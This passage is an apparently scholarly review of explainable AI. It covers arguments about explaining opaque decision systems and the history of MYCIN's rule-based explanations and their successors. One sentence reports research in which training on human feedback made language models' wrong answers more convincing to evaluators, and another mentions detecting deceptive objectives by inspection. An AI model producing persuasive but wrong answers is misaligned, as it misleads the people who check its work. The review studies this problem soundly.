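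Buijsman first answers them on their own terms, by asking which arrangement leads to the best outcomes. He begins by distinguishing the accuracy of a system from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it, since people may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. In one experiment he cites, recruiters helped by a more accurate system did worse than those helped by a less accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

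Decisions improve over time if people can challenge them and developers can find out what caused any mistakes. Accuracy measured on the day a system goes into use does not include these later corrections. Buijsman then adds arguments from autonomy and legitimacy, which would apply even if the outcomes were the same.

The weakest part of this case is the evidence that explanations improve reliance. Buijsman acknowledges that most studies of current methods show little or no benefit. He suggests that these methods failed to make the systems understandable, so the studies are weak evidence about the effects of real understanding. This may be right, but it makes his claim hard to refute, since he could dismiss any explanation that fails to help as not good enough. He does cite a few studies in which explanations tailored to the task helped people. He also accepts that the argument from outcomes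 no longer counts against an opaque system if it leads to better results despite these problems.

Buijsman does not conclude that hospitals and insurers should give up opaque systems. He proposes keeping the system's output separate from the final decision, and gives three examples:

- A system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. The doctor decides on the basis of the test results and can explain the diagnosis without mentioning the system.
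- In a Swedish breast screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, and either could send a woman for further tests.
- A health insurer pays claims automatically if they score highly enough. An employee examines the rest without any help from the system, so a person can explain every rejection.

A bank could copy the insurer by approving the safest applications automatically and giving the others to a loan officer who never sees the score. Any refusal would then come from a person who had reasons for it. The screening example answers the demand for explanation less convincingly. If only the system flags a woman's images, she has to come back for more tests and nobody can tell her why.

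### When an explanation adds something

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, begins by asking whether anyone can check a system's output independently. He considers only post-hoc explanations of individual outputs. If a system classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can take a biopsy. The biopsy gives the doctor control over the diagnosis, so Robbins sees no ethical value in also explaining the classification. The explanation could still have value for research. If it points to a feature that nobody had linked with skin cancer, that link may be worth testing even if the explanation is not a perfect account of the model.

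Similarly, people can judge a surprising chess move by whether it helps to win, and an explanation of the move can teach them to play better. But few decisions outside games have such clear results.

Other outputs cannot be checked independently. If a hiring system picks the candidate it rates as best and she does well, another candidate might still have done better. Robbins also puts loan refusals in this group. Explanations are most needed here, because people have to judge the considerations behind the choice.

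Robbins then argues that post-hoc methods can't meet this need. A powerful model may use patterns that have no equivalent in human language, so an explanation has to translate them. People who can't read the original can't tell whether the translation is good. A system may also have learned to use a combination of address, name and other details as a substitute for race, without anyone recognising it in the explanation. Robbins compares the method to asking an outside committee to work out why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members. He advises avoiding black-box models wherever people need to understand the decision.

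Two of these steps are open to doubt. A biopsy is a good check on moles that the system classifies as cancerous, but if the system classifies a dangerous mole as harmless, the doctor may not order one, and a strange explanation might be the only warning. The comparison with translation is also too pessimistic, because engineers can test an explanation for necessity and sufficiency without being able to read the model. But such tests would not reveal an unrecognised substitute for race, so Robbins's argument holds on that point.

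### Whether people meet the same standard

In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could fully explain its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that human decision-makers do not meet this standard. A loan officer's reasons for a refusal do not reveal the mental process behind it, a point Lipton also made about people in general. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who says that human credit checkers are more likely to approve a well-dressed young applicant than an unshaven one. The officer may not know that appearance affected him, and may sincerely give another reason.

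Zerilli and colleagues still support a right to explanation, but they want explanations of AI decisions to resemble the ones people give each other, which refer to beliefs and aims and leave out the underlying mechanism. In a later paper, *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli argues that such an explanation is often enough to judge whether a decision is justified, as long as it also tracks how the system behaves. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the double standard to people's mistaken belief that they understand how other humans decide.

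In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend a higher standard for machines with the example of a Boeing 737 Max crash that killed 189 people. In the language of beliefs and aims, the control system "believed" that the plane was going up and "decided" to push the nose down. This description is reasonable but would not help anyone prevent the next crash, because investigators had to know that the design depended heavily on a single sensor, which had failed. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people design algorithms and can change them far more easily than they can change a brain, so people bear more responsibility for how algorithms work.

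In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that humans may be just as opaque as AI systems but argues that their opacity is less dangerous. Hidden mental processes evolved slowly and are similar from person to person, so people have some idea of what to expect from them. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals. A prejudiced official will probably discriminate in familiar ways, while an AI system might discriminate in a way nobody has thought to look for.

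The objection is strongest against demands to give every applicant a complete account of a model's internal workings. It is much weaker for engineers and accident investigators, who have to repair the system. The reply from Günther and Kasirzadeh is also limited, because a network with billions of weights is harder to inspect than the design of a flight control system. But a flaw in a bank's model can affect more people than a loan officer's hidden habits, because the model assesses everyone who applies.

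### Whether inspection should decide if a system goes into use

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that evidence from inside a model should inform the decision to deploy it but not settle it. The paper compares AI systems with surgeons. Nobody needs a theory of how a surgeon thinks before letting her operate. Instead, she has to pass exams and practise under supervision, others monitor her results, and she can be sued or lose her licence.

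Permission should apply to a particular use of a system, since a model that does well at one task may fail at a similar one. Konrad and colleagues want each use to have a defined scope, independent checks, monitoring after release, a named responsible party, a way to appeal and a procedure for withdrawing permission. If any of the six is missing, the system should not go into use, however good the others are. They judge that credit decisions in the United States do well on responsibility and appeal but badly on monitoring. A refused applicant may get reasons, but the public usually can't see whether the lender's model is getting worse.

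Konrad and colleagues support their argument with a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect signs of a hazard inside a model and how well its answers reflected them. They take this to show that understanding a model does not bring control over it. The result also supports looking inside the model, since it held information about the hazard that was missing from its answers. They accept that inspection may be the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and object only to making it the sole test. Their own scheme still requires considerable scrutinisability, because people need reasons in order to appeal and outsiders need records in order to check.

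### Why more trust is a doubtful goal

Companies and researchers often hope that explanations will increase trust in AI. This is an improvement only if trust rises more for correct outputs than for wrong ones. Suppose a loan officer sees 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. At first he accepts 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, so he makes 80 correct decisions (70 acceptances and 10 rejections). After the bank adds a fluent explanation to each recommendation, he accepts 78 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. He now accepts 96 recommendations instead of 80, but he still makes only 80 correct decisions (78 acceptances and 2 rejections).

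A persuasive explanation can have this effect because it can be fluent whether or not the decision is right. Konrad and colleagues cite research in which training language models on human feedback made their wrong answers more convincing to the people evaluating them. Hill warns that plausible reasons given after a decision could hide the parts of the process that would otherwise alarm people. Letting people experiment with a system can also mislead them. Selbst and Barocas discuss online tools that show how a credit score would respond to a new card or loan, and worry that with a complicated model such tools could "do more to placate than elucidate". After trying a few changes, a user may infer a simple rule that the model does not follow and feel that she understands the model.

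Experiments on whether people spot wrong outputs therefore measure the value of an explanation better than surveys of trust do. In the example above, a survey would show that the officer trusted the system more, even though his decisions had not improved.

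## How MYCIN answered questions about its reasoning

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a medical program that explained its advice by displaying the rules it had used. This left little room for fluent but unfounded explanations, and a doctor who disagreed could point to a particular rule or fact.

MYCIN was a program that gave advice on bacterial infections of the blood and, later, meningitis. It asked a doctor for the patient's details and laboratory results, listed the bacteria that were probably responsible and recommended antibiotics. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (van Melle, 1978) includes a sample consultation about a 55-year-old man, which ends with four suspected bacteria and one drug, gentamicin, that covers all of them. MYCIN never went into routine use in hospitals, but its designers wrote in detail about how it explained its reasoning, and *Rule-Based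 Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects many of their papers.

### Rules that a doctor could read

Most of MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules, which the researchers worked out with specialists in infectious disease. The original system had 200 rules, and by 1978 it had almost 500. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, includes this one, here in slightly plainer words:

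> If the organism is gram-positive, and it is a coccus, and it grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

A gram stain is a dye test that divides bacteria into gram-positive and gram-negative, and a coccus is a round bacterium. The 0.7 is the specialist's estimate of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

MYCIN's rules were written in LISP, a programming language that few doctors could read. But the rule writers used only 60 building blocks, each with a template for turning it into English. For example, the code (SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS) became "the morphology of the organism is coccus". To explain a conclusion, the program translated the same code it had run to reach it.

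Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) point out in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that a new rule made from the standard blocks needed no description of its own. This saved work and prevented anyone from writing a description that made a rule sound better than it was, at least as long as the templates were accurate.

### Working backwards from a goal

A program can chain rules together in two directions. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* gives the example of a program with the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". In forward chaining, the program starts from the data, so given A, it concludes B and then C.

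MYCIN mainly used backward chaining, which starts from the goal. To find out whether C is true, the program looks for rules that conclude C. It finds one that requires B, so B becomes the new goal. The rule for B requires A, and if no rule can establish A, the program asks the user.

To identify an organism, MYCIN retrieved the rules with conclusions about identity and tried them in turn. Any condition it could not yet settle became a subgoal with its own list of rules. If the rules failed to supply a fact, the program asked the doctor, and if the doctor did not know either, it ignored the rule that needed the fact. Van Melle also describes how the program saved time by checking each rule for conditions already known to be false before working through it, and dropping the rule if it found one.

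Backward chaining made it easy for MYCIN to justify its questions. It asked nearly every question to get information for a rule it was using to pursue a goal, so it could reply to "why do you ask?" by displaying the rule and the goal.

### Climbing and descending the history tree

During a consultation, MYCIN built a reasoning trace called the history tree. Each entry represented a goal and recorded whether the program had asked the doctor or tried rules, which rules had succeeded, and why the others had failed. Each subgoal appeared below the rule that had made it necessary.

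Scott and colleagues print a dialogue about a patient with an unidentified organism in his or her blood. By the fifteenth question, one branch of the tree looked like this:

- Goal: find the identity of the organism, using rule 3
  - Goal: find the category of the organism, using rule 37
    - Goal: find out whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, by asking question 15

The doctor types WHY instead of answering question 15. The program shows her what her answer will affect. It moves up one level and displays the goal of determining the organism's category, along with rule 37, which connects the question to that goal. It lists the conditions of the rule that it has already established, which are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). It lists separately the condition that is still open, which is that the patient did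 not catch the infection in hospital. If that is true, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

She types WHY again, and the program moves up to the next level. It needs the category to find the identity, and it displays rule 3. The rule compares the organism with the members of its family and gives strong evidence (0.9) for those that match it on certain properties.

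The doctor then asks about the facts behind the first answer. Each line of an explanation has a number, and line 1.3 states that the organism is facultative. She types HOW 1.3, and the program goes down to the rule that supports this statement, rule 27, which had given 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow with oxygen). Finally, she types HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain. The program replies "You said so" and refers her to question 11.

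This reply takes the doctor to the end of the path, something she typed herself. If she had entered the wrong laboratory result, she could discover it here. She could also go up one level and find a rule she disagreed with. In Creel's terms, the history tree provided run transparency, because it recorded what happened in this consultation as well as what the rules allowed in general.

Doctors could also type questions in ordinary English, during the consultation or after it. The program handled them crudely, by matching them against about 50 patterns and a dictionary of about 1,400 words, but it could explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it found the one rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus, rule 33. It replied that it had never tried the rule because one of the conditions, that the organism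 was a coccus, was already false. The user could then ask how it had established that, and learn that the organism was definitely a rod.

Long chains of rules were a problem, since a doctor might have to type WHY many times and read several trivial steps. Randall Davis, who designed the WHY and HOW commands, describes a partial solution in his chapter *Explanation* (1980). He measured the size of each step by

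−log(strength of the rule)

A rule that is true by definition has a strength of 1, so it counts as a step of size 0, and weaker rules count as bigger steps. The program scaled the distance to the top of the tree to 10. If a doctor typed WHY 4, the program covered about four-tenths of that distance in a single answer. If the answer was too condensed, she could type EXPLAIN to get the missing steps. Davis admits that the measure is rough. Two rules of equal strength count as equally informative even if the doctor has known one of them for years.

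### Certainty factors and what the doctor saw of them

Most of MYCIN's rules gave evidence for a conclusion without proving it, so the program gave each fact a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). Zero meant there was no evidence or the evidence was evenly balanced. Doctors could also give uncertain answers to the program's questions.

Suppose the program has a certainty of 1 that an organism is gram-positive, 0.8 that it is a coccus and 0.9 that it grows in chains. The streptococcus rule applies, but the program treats its conditions as only as certain as the weakest one, here 0.8. It multiplies this by the strength of the rule:

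0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

Now suppose a second rule also points to streptococcus and contributes 0.4. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the formula for combining two pieces of favourable evidence, X and Y:

X + Y(1 − X) = 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.736

The first rule leaves a gap of 0.44 between the evidence and certainty, and the second rule closes 40% of that gap. The total is the same whichever rule is applied first.

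If the doctor asked how the program knew that the organism was a streptococcus, she would see the two rule numbers with running totals of 0.56 and 0.74, but not the 0.4 or the multiplication by 0.8. Scott and colleagues print a real display like this for *E. coli*, in which the total rises from 0.47 to 0.55 and then to 0.74 as three rules succeed. The display also includes the doctor's earlier answer, which gave *E. coli* a certainty of 0.3. A reader can work backwards through the formula to calculate that the second rule contributed about 0.15 and the third about 0.42. Few doctors would do this during a consultation, although they could display each rule and ask about its conditions.

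The translation into English could also hide how weak the evidence was. In a dialogue that van Melle prints, one condition is that "the identity of ORGANISM-1 is known". The doctor types HOW and learns that a single rule had suggested a type of streptococcus with a certainty of 0.29. The program counted an identity as known once its certainty passed 0.2, which is not what a doctor would mean by "known". Davis found that users often misunderstood such phrases, so he had the program print the numerical range as well.

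The numbers had deeper problems, partly because many small pieces of evidence add up quickly. Ten rules that each contribute 0.3 give 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. The result could also depend on how people divided their knowledge into rules. Suppose a specialist thinks that any of three findings supports a diagnosis with a strength of 0.5, and that all three together are no better than one. The researchers would normally have written three rules, which together give 0.875 rather than 0.5 if all three findings are present.

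MYCIN's earlier method of combining evidence for and against a conclusion had caused mistakes. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the total to 0.999, but a single contrary rule of 0.8 would reduce it to 0.199, just below the threshold of 0.2, and the program would ignore the conclusion. Van Melle changed the formula in about 1977, so the same evidence gave more than 0.99.

The number for a rule's strength also combined likelihood with caution. Specialists gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, an often deadly bacterium that resists most common antibiotics, so that the program would not miss it. A doctor who read the number could not tell how much each had contributed.

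According to *The Certainty-Factor Model*, certainty factors became the standard way of handling uncertainty in rule-based systems. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later favoured belief networks, which are similar but follow probability theory. The main weakness for someone inspecting a decision was that MYCIN could show where a total came from but not what the numbers measured.

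### From a debugging command to TEIRESIAS

The WHY command began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Shortliffe had added a command called RULE that displayed, in LISP, the rule MYCIN was working on. At the project's weekly meetings, the researchers realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. They wrote templates to translate the rules, and for a while RULE was MYCIN's only form of explanation.

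In a 1973 essay that strongly influenced the group, Anthony Gorry of MIT argued that a medical program must identify the steps and facts behind its conclusions so that an expert can correct them. The RULE command fell short of this because it displayed only one step. Davis renamed it WHY, added the history tree so that users could climb to the top, and wrote the HOW command for going down. The researchers had assumed that doctors would want explanations, and a later survey of 200 physicians supported this assumption.

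Davis also used the trace for Gorry's purpose, to let medical experts correct the program. He built a second program, TEIRESIAS, that let an expert challenge MYCIN's conclusions, trace an error to its source and add or change a rule without writing LISP. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) demonstrates TEIRESIAS using the case of a patient with a blood infection.

MYCIN had named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as the likely causes. The expert replied that *Pseudomonas* should not be there and that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*, were missing. TEIRESIAS started with the wrong answer and used the trace to find the rule behind it:

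1. Rule 184 had suggested *Pseudomonas*, partly because the organism's category was not known. The expert accepted the rule but said that this condition should have been false, since the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae.
2. TEIRESIAS looked for rules that could have established this category and found two, rules 50 and 116. Both had failed. Rule 50, for example, applied only to infections that patients had caught in hospital.
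3. The expert said that both rules were correct and had been right to fail, so a rule had to be missing.
4. The expert typed a new rule in English. TEIRESIAS misread it at first, splitting each line into two conditions, and the expert corrected the translation.
5. TEIRESIAS compared the new rule with similar ones and suggested another condition, about where the organism had entered the body. The expert accepted it.
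6. TEIRESIAS ran the consultation again with the doctor's original answers. *Pseudomonas* disappeared, and *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* appeared.

One new rule corrected all three errors because it gave MYCIN the category, which MYCIN also needed to apply another rule that suggested the two missing bacteria.

The expert could also have searched without guidance. In *Explanation*, Davis goes through the same case with HOW commands. The expert asks how MYCIN established that the category was not known, gets the two failed rules, and asks about each to see which conditions were not met. In this mode, HOW lists failed rules, which the program normally left out to keep its answers short.

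The demonstration is weaker evidence than it seems, because Davis created the fault by deleting a rule and then acted as the expert, so he knew what was missing. The rerun covered only one patient, so it could not show whether the new rule would cause mistakes about others. Still, the trace contained everything needed to narrow a wrong diagnosis down to a missing rule about one category of bacteria. The same questions would also have exposed a faulty rule, since TEIRESIAS prompted the expert at each stage to say whether the rules were correct.

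TEIRESIAS also made the expert write down a reason for the change. Specialists on the project had sometimes come across an old rule that seemed to make little sense, and nobody could remember why it was there. Each new rule therefore carried its author's name, the date, the reason and the patient whose case had prompted it, an early example of recording provenance for a single rule.

### What the method depended on

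MYCIN's explanations worked because people had written the rules and could read them. Each rule contained about as much medical knowledge as a specialist would mention to a colleague in a single remark, so a doctor could judge it on its own. The explanations did not cover why a rule was medically sound, which was Clancey's main criticism in the later paper *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*.

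The explanations also came from the same rules and records that had produced the answer, which was a strong reason to think they were faithful. Davis put faithfulness ahead of making them easy to understand. He describes the temptation to "dress things up just a bit" and hide the less impressive parts of MYCIN's behaviour. He resisted it because an explanation that hid those parts would have been useless for finding errors.

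Doctors could inspect MYCIN's diagnosis much more fully than its prescription. When MYCIN made its final choice of drugs, it weighed side effects and tried to use as few drugs as possible, but this process was largely in complicated LISP code that the WHY and HOW commands could not display. Doctors could also get a puzzling answer if they asked about the first eight or nine questions of a consultation, which came from special start-up routines.

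Faithfulness also depended on the programmers. The explanation program could read MYCIN's rules but not the interpreter, the part of MYCIN that chose which rules to try and when, so the programmers had written their own understanding of the interpreter into the explanation routines. Almost any change to the interpreter meant rewriting these routines, and if someone had forgotten, MYCIN could have given a clear but incorrect account of its behaviour.

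Davis did not claim that the method would work for every program. Replaying a program's steps explains its behaviour only if the steps are at the right level of detail. A player learns almost nothing from a chess program's report that it "picked the best choice", and would learn no more from a list of every operation in the processor. Rules happened to suit medical diagnosis. Davis thought that explanation had to be designed in from the start, because nobody knew how to add it to an arbitrary program afterwards. He expected replay to be least useful for programs that mainly do arithmetic. A complete record of the calculations for an electrical circuit would teach a reader little about the physics unless she could already interpret each number.

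## What a list of rules leaves out

MYCIN could show a doctor every rule behind a diagnosis, but she might still be unable to judge whether the rules made sense. William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, noticed this with one of its simplest rules, which was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight years old. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he understood every word of the rule but could not see why it was correct.

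Doctors avoid giving tetracycline to children because it settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN gave the right advice without any record of this reason, because the drug damages the teeth through the same steps in every child. Doctors themselves had mostly stopped thinking about such steps. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reports that when researchers asked doctors to justify rules they followed, the doctors often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively.

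The missing reasons matter most in unusual cases. If a child might die of an infection, a doctor may decide that blackened teeth are the lesser harm, but only if she knows that the rule is there to protect teeth. Clancey also mentions meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides*, which appeared unexpectedly in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught it by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but this time freak winds had carried the fungus to them. Working this out required an understanding of how the disease spread, which a program with only the usual rules lacked.

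### Teaching from MYCIN's rules

Clancey studied the problem while building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The rules came from experts and already had explanations attached, so Clancey was surprised by how little the explanations helped students. Students have to solve the next case themselves, so they need to know why a rule holds and how to decide what to ask next. MYCIN's WHY command showed only which rule needed a piece of information and what the rule was for.

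Rule 535 shows what was absent. Its conditions, slightly reworded, are:

1. The infection that requires treatment is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available, with no direct laboratory observation of the organism.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five are true, there is evidence that the cause is *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

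MYCIN displayed the rule's five conditions as items of the same kind, but only the one about alcoholism is the evidence that the rule is about. The conditions about meningitis, circumstantial evidence and bacteria set the context. The program worked through conditions in order, so it established that the patient had meningitis before asking whether the meningitis was bacterial. Moving from the general to the specific is a sensible way to diagnose, but this strategy appeared only in the order of the conditions.

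The rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics and put the age condition before the one about alcoholism so that the program would not ask about a child's drinking. Swapping these last two conditions would leave the rule logically the same, but the program could then ask about drinking before it had checked the child's age. A student reading the rule might reasonably conclude that being over 17 is itself a sign of pneumococcal meningitis.

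The rule also leaves out why alcoholism matters. *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat. Alcoholics may breathe secretions from there into their lungs, and the bacteria can then travel through the blood to the membranes around the brain. Alcoholism also weakens the body's defences. Clancey's group wrote a program that added explanations of this kind to MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. The program removed conditions that only set the context or prevented silly questions, leaving a single condition in the vast majority of rules. It then linked that condition to a stage in the usual course of an infection, such as entering the body or reaching the site of the disease.

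The order of the questions could also mislead a student. In one consultation, MYCIN asked about brain surgery, crowded housing, alcoholism, infection in hospital, two throat and ear conditions, removal of the spleen and burns. It tried the relevant rules in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when people had entered the rules, so a student might look for medical logic in the sequence that wasn't there.

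Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three types, which the original version of his paper, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, describes as lying outside MYCIN's way of representing rules:

- **Strategy** is the plan for deciding which goals and possibilities to pursue first.
- **Structure** is the set of categories that organise diseases and findings, such as common and unusual causes of meningitis. MYCIN had no explicit statement even that *E. coli* is a bacterium.
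- **Support** is the reason a rule is correct, such as the effect of tetracycline on teeth.

Readers sometimes need a simpler explanation rather than more detail. One MYCIN rule was a table that divided the amount of protein in a patient's spinal fluid into five ranges and gave several certainty factors for each. The expert behind it summarised the main point by saying that low protein suggests a virus, while high protein suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. When asked to explain further, the expert said that infection stimulates protein production. Both statements are less precise than the table, but a student could understand and remember them. Clancey concluded that people are satisfied with an explanation when it reaches something they already know. The tetracycline explanation, for example, can stop at black teeth because most readers already know why people don't want them.

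Clancey argues against relying on rules rewritten to include the causes, because a doctor often cannot observe the intermediate causal steps. For example, she often infers from the diagnosis how the bacteria entered the body. In his account, experts mostly go directly from findings to likely diseases, then use a causal story to check that everything fits. The justification for a rule may therefore be true and useful without being a step on the path from data to decision.

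### Causal links and the reader's level

Wallis and Shortliffe (1982) built a prototype that stored causes explicitly and adjusted its explanations to the user. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* demonstrates it with a simplified account of how an overactive parathyroid gland leads to kidney stones. Each concept in the causal chain has a score for complexity and another for importance. Users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10.

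The program always includes the two ends of the chain. Between them, it includes concepts whose complexity is from the user's level to two points above it, and any concept whose importance is at least two points above the user's level. The table shows how this works for users who rate themselves 3 and 6.

| Step in the chain | Complexity | Importance | Level 3 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid gland | 3 | 8 | Shown | Shown |
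| More cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule | 9 | 1 | – | – |
| More activity in cells that break down bone | 8 | 1 | – | Shown |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | – | Shown |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | Shown | Shown |
| High calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | – | Shown |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | – | – |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Shown | Shown |

At level 3, the user learns that the gland causes high blood calcium, which causes the stones. At level 6, blood calcium would be too simple to mention, but the program includes it because of its importance score. When users ask for more, the program raises the upper limit on complexity by another two points.

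The shorter explanation leaves out steps without contradicting them, so a beginner can start with it and then examine the rest. The scores are the weak part because the person who built the system set them by hand, and because a single number for expertise cannot represent a doctor who knows a lot about hormones and little about kidneys. Wallis and Shortliffe suggest adjusting the scores during a conversation, but the prototype did not do this.

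They also distinguish the direction of a cause from the direction of an inference. Diagnosis usually goes from an effect to its cause, which is less certain because the effect may have other causes. In their example, the program infers that a fetus's blood cells are breaking down from a high level of bilirubin, a product of that breakdown, in the fluid around the fetus. When asked why, it describes how bilirubin gets from the fetus into the fluid, then warns that the mother's blood could also be the source, after an injury or an earlier needle test. MYCIN would have shown a certainty factor here. A list of other causes is more useful for checking the conclusion, because the doctor can look up whether the woman has had the test.

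### How XPLAIN kept the reasons for its own code

William Swartout, then at MIT, tried to recover the missing reasons from the process of writing the program. Programmers need to know why a step is there when they write it, but they leave the reason out because the program can run without it. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) compares this to baking a cake successfully without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

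His test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. Too much digitalis is poisonous, and some patients are unusually sensitive to it. An early version of the Advisor explained itself by translating its code into English. When a doctor asked why it needed the patient's blood calcium level, it answered that it was trying to begin therapy, that this involved checking sensitivities, and that it was now checking the one due to calcium. The answer was true but didn't explain why calcium mattered.

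The program's record of how it had dealt with a patient's myxedema, a thyroid disease, was even less helpful. It showed that the program had added the disease to two lists, removed it from a third and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. The lists were bookkeeping for the computer, which a doctor didn't need to see. The record only implied the important fact, that the program was going to cut the dose by a third.

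In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows use the Advisor and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing digitalis. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The early version of the Advisor could not have given this answer. Swartout did not analyse the questions formally, so the trial shows that users sometimes ask for reasons, but not how often.

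Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, included an automatic programmer that wrote the Advisor's code and kept a record of how it had done so. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, describes how it produced the part that deals with sensitivity:

1. People supplied medical facts. Low potassium and high calcium in the blood each make it more likely that the wrong part of the heart will set its pace. Digitalis has the same effect, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.
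2. People also supplied a general principle for prescribing drugs. If a patient has a condition that contributes to a danger, and the drug contributes to the same danger, reduce the dose.
3. The automatic programmer searched the facts for conditions that matched the principle. It found low potassium and high calcium, among others, and wrote a check for each.
4. It then had to decide what the Advisor should do if a patient had both. According to the facts, neither condition caused the other and their effects added up, so it arranged for two reductions, one after the other.
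5. It stored every step in a tree that ran from the goal of administering digitalis down to simple operations such as multiplication.

Suppose the finished program prompts a doctor for the patient's potassium level and she types "why?" XPLAIN uses the tree to find the principle and the facts behind the question. It then generates an explanation that low potassium and digitalis both disturb the heart's pacing, so the program reduces the dose when potassium is low to guard against digitalis poisoning. If she asks the same about calcium, she gets a shorter answer that points out the similarity to potassium.

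She can also ask how the program handled a particular patient. In Swartout's example, the patient's calcium level was 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplied a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. XPLAIN leaves the bookkeeping out of its explanations to doctors, but a programmer maintaining the system can display it.

An older method was to write English text for each part of a program and display it on request. A programmer could change the code and forget to update the text. XPLAIN avoided this because its code and its explanations came from the same facts and principles. But it could not justify the facts themselves, which people had entered. A false claim about potassium would have produced both a faulty check and a convincing explanation of it.

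Writing the facts down exposed one mistake. The early Advisor treated myxedema as a condition that made patients more sensitive to digitalis. When Swartout tried to fit myxedema to the principle, its effect did not add to the others as it should have. He went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. The Advisor should have handled it in a different part of the calculation. In this case, having to state the reasons helped before any doctor had read an explanation.

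XPLAIN rebuilt only parts of the Advisor. It did not yet assess whether the drug was helping the patient, and it could not explain why it made two reductions when two conditions occurred together. Swartout acknowledged that this decision rested on medical knowledge and that doctors should be able to ask about it.

### Stating the strategy separately

Clancey and a colleague reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, to make MYCIN's strategy visible. MYCIN already had a few rules about the order for using other rules. For a pelvic abscess, one of these favoured trying rules about Enterobacteriaceae before rules about gram-positive rods. The principle behind it was to consider common causes first, but a student could not have learned this from the rule, and every other disease would have needed its own rule.

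NEOMYCIN stored the principle once, in general terms, and recorded separately which causes were common or unusual for each disease. For bacterial meningitis, for example, it could apply the instruction to pursue unusual causes. It looked up the bacteria labelled unusual, added them to its list of possibilities and investigated each. This led it to a low white blood cell count as a relevant finding, but it first asked more broadly whether anything had weakened the patient's defences, as a doctor would. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) addresses how to explain this strategy to users.

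The reorganisation took many hours of discussion with the people who had written the rules, because nobody had recorded what each condition was for. Some of the strategy also remained hidden. The order of NEOMYCIN's general instructions made it compare alternatives at one level before going into detail, but the program still didn't include the reason for that order. In his 1993 article, Clancey adds that spelling out exactly when to use a principle can make a program less flexible, because it then needs more information before it can act and may not apply the principle where it would have helped.

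### Building a new line of reasoning for the reader

All these systems were meant to make the program's own reasoning easier to understand. Michael Wick and William Thompson dropped the assumption that an explanation must follow that reasoning. *Reconstructive Explanation* argues that ordinary traces suit the engineers who maintain a system better than the people who use it. A good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information to support the result. Wick and Thompson therefore treat explanation as a separate problem, which a program solves after it has reached its answer. *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992) develops the idea further.

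According to Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, the explanation program Rex left the expert system unchanged and built its own causal chain afterwards. This was a practical advantage over XPLAIN, which required people to build the whole system with explanation in mind.

Suppose MYCIN has concluded that *Diplococcus* caused an alcoholic patient's meningitis. Its trace would include the rules it tried in numerical order, including many that failed. A reconstructed explanation could instead start with the patient's drinking and follow the bacteria from the throat to the lungs, the blood and the brain. A doctor could understand this in a few seconds and compare it with what she knows about the patient.

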